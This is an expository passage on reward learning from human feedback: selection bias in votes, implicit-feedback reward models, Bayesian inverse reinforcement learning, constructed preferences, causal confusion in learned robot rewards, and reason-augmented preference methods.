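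Their method sorts conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all conversations, including those without votes. It also uses rough prior knowledge of how often users upvote and how strongly downvotes outweigh upvotes. In simulations with known answers, its estimates of overall quality were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw votes. Similar methods without the prior knowledge were off by 22 to 33.

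### When silence is the only negative signal

Clicks and copies are harder to interpret than votes, because there is usually no button for displeasure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is also inclined to act. Let p be the chance that a user likes an answer and t the chance that the user is inclined to act, and suppose the two are independent for any given answer. Then

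P(copied) = pt

P(liked | not copied) = p(1 − t)/(1 − pt).

If users like 60% of answers, and copy 30% of the ones they like and none of the others, they copy 18% of all answers but like 51% of the ones they don't copy. Treating every uncopied answer as a failure would mislabel about half of them. The error also varies by task, because people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy part of a casual conversation.

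The method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate p and another to estimate t. For each uncopied answer, it calculates from the current estimates how likely the user was to have liked it, then trains both networks on those probabilities. The researchers prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. But a copy rate of 18% fits p = 0.6 and t = 0.3 just as well as p = 0.3 and t = 0.6. Without further assumptions about how liking and copying depend on the text, copy data can't be used to distinguish a good answer that people rarely copy from a poor one that they copy whenever they like it.

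In tests on UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's scores explained 52% of the variation in preferences. The best alternative method explained 48%, and a model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked explained 15%. On a safety data set, ImplicitRM explained 79%, the best alternative 75%, and the model that treated uncopied answers as disliked 55%.

The researchers simulated the copies from existing ratings. They describe users as always copying an answer they liked, and they then hid some of the copies at random, so whether a liked answer had a recorded copy didn't depend on its topic. The test shows that the method works when some copies are missing, but it doesn't recreate the difference between factual questions and casual conversation that the method is meant to handle. The networks also started from the internal representations of an existing reward model, which gave them a good basis for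 recognising what people like.

### How selection changes the two predictions

Selection does little harm to the theory if it depends only on the text. Suppose users vote more often on code than on poems, but equally often whether they are pleased or displeased. A given answer then has the same chance of approval among voters as among all readers. The voters' data has too few poems, which is an ordinary covariate shift.

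Even though the text causes the reader's judgment, unlabeled data can help if that judgment affects whether the reader votes, because a missing vote is then partly an effect of the judgment. For example, if a developer knows that 30% of pleased readers vote and 10% of displeased readers do, and 22% of an answer's readers voted, the developer can infer that 60% of all the answer's readers were pleased. The developer doesn't need to see whether any vote was up or down.

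A developer can learn that a feature matters to readers just from which texts received votes. Suppose a chatbot gives detailed and brief answers equally often, and 90% of readers like the detailed ones while 30% like the brief ones. If 30% of pleased readers and 10% of displeased readers vote, detailed answers get votes from 28% of their readers and brief ones from 16%, so 64% of the answers with votes are detailed. The developer can see this excess without knowing whether the votes were positive or negative. But to tell which kind of answer readers prefer, the developer must know whether pleased or displeased readers vote more.

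The prediction that the label rule stays stable can also fail. The 82% approval for the entertaining answer holds only while the voting rates stay the same. If the app starts asking for a vote after every answer and everybody responds, approval drops to 60%, even though the text and the readers' tastes haven't changed.

A developer could measure the voting rates by asking a random sample of users for a verdict. If 60% of those asked about the entertaining answer are pleased, the 18 upvotes and 4 downvotes from ordinary use imply that 30% of pleased users and 10% of displeased users vote. The developer could then use these rates to correct the votes on similar answers. This works only if nearly everyone in the sample responds, since otherwise the survey has the same selection problem as the votes.

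## Robots that learn from comparisons and from demonstrations

Robots, like chatbots, can learn from people's reactions to their behaviour, but they can also learn by watching what people do. In a comparison, a person watches two clips of a robot and picks the better one. The behaviour in the clips influences the choice, so a reward model that predicts the choice learns in the causal direction, as *SURF*'s did. In a demonstration, the person performs the task with a goal in mind, and a robot that infers this goal from the person's actions learns in the anticausal direction.

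### From behaviour back to the goal

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and estimates the reward behind it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward).

The last factor is the robot's belief about the person's reward before it observes them. The preceding factor models how a person with a given reward would act. A common model gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

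Suppose a person walks round a white rug instead of across it, and the robot considers two goals. If the person wants to keep the rug clean, going round is worth 2 and crossing is worth 0. If the person wants to arrive quickly, going round is worth 0 and crossing is worth 1. With β = 1,

P(round | clean) = e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88

P(round | quick) = 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27.

If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person wants a clean rug is now 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. If the robot had initially given that goal a 20% chance, the probability rises to 45%, then to 73% after the person takes the same route again.

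Ramachandran and Amir prove that a robot in this position minimises its expected loss by choosing the action that is best under the average of the possible rewards. At 45%, going round is worth 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 on average and crossing is worth 0.55. The robot should therefore go round, even though speed is still the more likely goal.

For tasks with many steps, they replace the reward of an option with the total reward that would follow from an action if every later action were the best one available. In simulated decision problems with up to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier method that returned a single reward.

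A reward is also useful in a new room. People with the same goal take new routes there, so P(behaviour | reward) changes, but the robot can work out those routes from the floor plan. Similarly, when the generator changes, a developer with label-first answers can recalculate how likely each instruction is to produce a given text.

### Goals and irrationality

The 77% depends on the assumed value of β. The table shows what the robot would conclude from the same walk for other values of β, if both goals seemed equally likely at first.

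| β | How the person is assumed to choose | Probability that the person wants a clean rug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Almost always picks the better option | 95% |
| 1 | Often picks the better option | 77% |
| 0 | Picks at random | 50% |
| −1 | Tends to pick the worse option | 14% |

The robot also needs accurate information about the person's options. If a sleeping dog was blocking the rug, the person had to walk around it, so their path isn't evidence for either goal. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes this problem as a mismatch between the choices a person could have considered and the ones the robot assumes.

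More observations don't correct a wrong model of the person. Suppose the person walks around the rug out of habit, because a table used to stand there. With β = 1, each walk multiplies the odds that the person wants the rug kept clean by about 3.3. After ten walks, the robot puts those odds at roughly 142,000 to 1, although the person doesn't care about the rug.

The robot can't learn the right model from behaviour alone either, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. Walking round the rug is consistent with wanting a clean rug and planning well. It is equally consistent with wanting a dirty rug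 and always doing the opposite of what would achieve it, or with wanting nothing and walking round the rug regardless.

In the formula for β, reversing the signs of both β and the reward changes nothing, because e^(β × reward) = e^((−β) × (−reward)).

Some ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is less serious than Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and watching a person in more environments can rule out many rewards if the person acts optimally. Their problem remains even if the robot knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward it can't rule out.

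When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the same K that defines the independence of mechanisms. They argue that the absurd explanations are among the simplest. If the planner ignores the reward, the explanation doesn't have to describe one. The opposite explanation is about as short as the sensible one because it only adds two minus signs. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

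This limits how much the independence of mechanisms can help a robot. A person's goals and planning ability may well be independent, and if the robot could observe the goals, it could describe the two separately. But it observes only the behaviour, and the shortest description of behaviour doesn't have to include a goal.

In semi-supervised learning terms, all of the robot's data is unlabeled. In the label-first world, one could learn from unlabeled pairs that quality mattered but not which end of the scale was good, and a few labels were enough to determine that. But nobody can label the robot's data with the true reward. The robot can ask a person, but the answer is more behaviour, which it can interpret only with a model of how people answer questions.

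Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers have to add normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's rewards or planning that can't be inferred from observation. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests people share such assumptions.

### A comparison as evidence of values

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one formula for demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of feedback. They treat each as a choice c from a set of options C:

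P(c | reward, C) = e^(β × reward of c) / (sum of e^(β × reward) over all options in C).

In a comparison, C contains the two clips, and with β = 1 the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, C contains everything the person could have done. When somebody switches a robot off, C contains switching it off and letting it carry on. Even a carpet nobody has walked on can be evidence, because people must have chosen to walk elsewhere.

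If the robot shows the person a clip of each route and the person picks the one that goes round the rug, the probabilities are again 0.88 and 0.27 and the answer is again 77%, so the comparison is as informative as the walk was. Without the person's choice, the two clips would leave the robot at 50%, because the person's values had no part in producing them. The robot can learn from the walk without any such choice, because the person's values helped produce the walk itself.

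The graph for a comparison is therefore

behaviour → label ← values,

and the robot can use it in either direction.

| Data | What the robot knows | What it infers | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The verdict | Causal |
| Comparison | The clips and the verdict | The person's values | Anticausal |
| Demonstration | The person's goal and the room | The behaviour | Causal |
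| Demonstration | The behaviour and the room | The person's goal | Anticausal |

Whether the learning is causal or anticausal depends on which variable the robot infers. The same applies to a chatbot's reward model when a developer treats its scores as a description of what people value, rather than as predictions of which answer a rater will pick.

Predicting raters' verdicts and estimating their values require different treatment of mistakes. Suppose raters pick the clip on the left 60% of the time when both are equally good. A model that predicts verdicts should include this bias, but an estimate of the raters' values should leave it out. A developer can test the predictions against new verdicts but can't test the estimated values this way, because nobody records the values themselves.

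A rater's beliefs also affect which option they choose. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of a short path that only a very capable robot can take safely. A rater who overestimates the robot may prefer that path, and a developer could mistake this choice for indifference to danger. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about the robot's abilities changed their preferences.

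Demonstrations usually carry more information than comparisons, because the person chooses from more options. A choice between two clips gives at most one bit, while a choice among 1,000 routes can give about ten. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the best feedback at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

### Preferences that form when somebody asks

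Inferring values from a choice assumes that the values existed before the choice. Many psychologists doubt this. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it.

In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, people chose between two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. People chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the first asked a higher price for the second. A robot would infer one ranking from their choices and the opposite ranking from their prices.

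Slovic's explanation for preference reversals is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money. When researchers replaced the money with prizes such as dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Economists who set out to discredit the original finding ruled out a long list of possible flaws and still found reversals.

Recent studies report similar problems in preference data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. People didn't report the swap in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, but it doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since people can choose for good reasons and then forget which unfamiliar text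 they picked.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who rated the same thing more than once. One participant in the PRISM data set scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 57% of these the person had no real preference, and that in 32% the person had formed one on the spot. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent cases.

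They also studied ratings of how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. These figures come from only three pairs of prompts. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because those raters tended to give lower harm scores. The link between inconsistency and lower scores may be partly mechanical, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

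Other researchers think the case for constructed preferences goes too far. *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* argues that much of the evidence reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs, and that some well-known experiments used unusual tasks. It also argues that it is often useful to assume people have stable preferences that don't depend on context. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability*, calls this idea of "inherent" preferences unclear but agrees that a constructed preference can be stable. The dispute is partly about what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences* points out that if the word just means sensitive to context, all preferences are constructed.

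Ghafouri and colleagues don't reject all preference data either. They regard a preference as real to the extent that it lasts over time, survives rewording of the question, predicts what the person does and fits the person's related attitudes. Many comparisons in which one answer is clearly better probably meet these criteria. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference.

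Constructed preferences barely weaken the claim that predicting verdicts is causal. The text still comes first, and the wording of the question becomes another cause of the verdict, so a new questionnaire can change P(label | text) just as new raters can. Constructed preferences are a bigger problem for inferring values, because there may be no settled ranking to recover. The robot might still learn which considerations a person tends to weigh, such as cleanliness and speed. It would have to see the person choose on several occasions, and between differently described options, to find out whether the ranking is stable.

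### Accurate reward models and failed robots

Even when preferences are stable, comparisons may not show which features of the behaviour matter. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with simulated robots on three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. A program compared clips using a known reward, so there were no human errors. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons and then trained the robot on that model. The table compares these robots with robots trained on the true reward.

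| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Robot's success with the learned reward | With the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the failed behaviour higher than the successful behaviour, so the training method did not cause the failures.

The feeding robot, for example, was trained on comparisons of clips in which the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, which is negative behind it. The true reward included a term like −|d|, but the model learned something closer to −d. The two are identical as long as the spoon stays in front. With the spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −20 and −d is +20, so the robot learned to move the spoon past the patient's face.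 The rule behind the verdicts stayed the same, but training led to behaviour that the comparisons hadn't covered, as it does with over-optimised chatbots.

The comparisons covered less behaviour than their number suggests. The 52,326 comparisons probably came from only about 324 clips, since 324 clips can form exactly that many pairs. The researchers made the clips by adding different amounts of randomness to a skilled robot's actions. The amount of randomness affected both how well the robot did and incidental features of its movement, so it may have been a common cause linking those features to the verdict. The reaching robot's model had picked up a slight association between speed and reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

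Removing irrelevant features from the input greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. In one version of the feeding task, hiding a relevant feature, the food, from the reward model reduced the success rate from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information. The reward model's accuracy on new pairs was a poor predictor of such failures. With some kinds of simulated rater error, it was as high as with perfect verdicts, although the robots did far worse.

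### Adding reasons to the comparisons

One remedy is to ask raters why they prefer a clip. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ReCouPLe. Suppose every comparison pairs a clip of a robot picking up a large red cube with a clip of it picking up a small blue one, and the rater always prefers the first. These choices fit a preference for large cubes and a preference for red ones equally well, but the reason "the cube is larger" shows that the rater is choosing by size.

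ReCouPLe uses a language model to turn the reason for a preference into a vector, and a second network to turn each clip into another vector. It splits each clip's vector into a part parallel to the reason's vector and a part perpendicular to it. Training makes the parallel part account for the preference. The strict version of the method also pushes the perpendicular part toward giving both clips the same reward. The looser version only requires the parallel part to account for more of the difference in reward between the clips than the perpendicular part does.

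To test the method, the researchers gave each simulated task its own colour scheme. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still preferred the clip with the larger cube.

| Training | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54.0% | 83.0% |
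| Both tasks, no reasons | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Both tasks, reasons as an additional training target | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe (strict) | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe (looser) | 63.3% | 80.7% |

All the models scored at least 94% before the swap. The rise from 54% to 82% matches the paper's headline claim of up to 1.5 times the accuracy under a shift. Compared with a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons, the improvement is 1.4 times. With four training tasks, though, both versions of the method did slightly worse than the model without reasons on pulling the larger cube.

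Adding reasons helped more than adding comparisons. Without reasons, doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised accuracy on picking from 60.0% to 69.3%, while strict ReCouPLe reached 82.0% with 1,000. Raters wouldn't have to explain every choice, since the strict version still reached 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons.

A second experiment tested reward models on a new task, picking up an object and placing it without a wall. The researchers had trained the models on pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. Accuracy in choosing between two clips was 54.7% without reasons and a still modest 66.3% with strict ReCouPLe. Hwang and colleagues report that robots trained with their method did up to twice as well on new tasks as those trained with the alternatives.

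The reasons in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward. With the cubes, it always gave the real reason. In the second experiment, it picked a reason at random, with more weight on the features that had contributed most to the verdict. Human reasons can be less dependable. Wu recalls a classic study in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they cited differences that didn't exist. Training on such reasons would make the reward model more confident in the wrong feature than the verdicts alone would justify.

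A developer can check a rater's stated reason by changing the feature the rater cited. If a rater prefers a clip "because the cube is larger", the developer can show the same two movements with cubes of equal size. If the rater still strongly prefers the same movement, size wasn't the main cause of the verdict.
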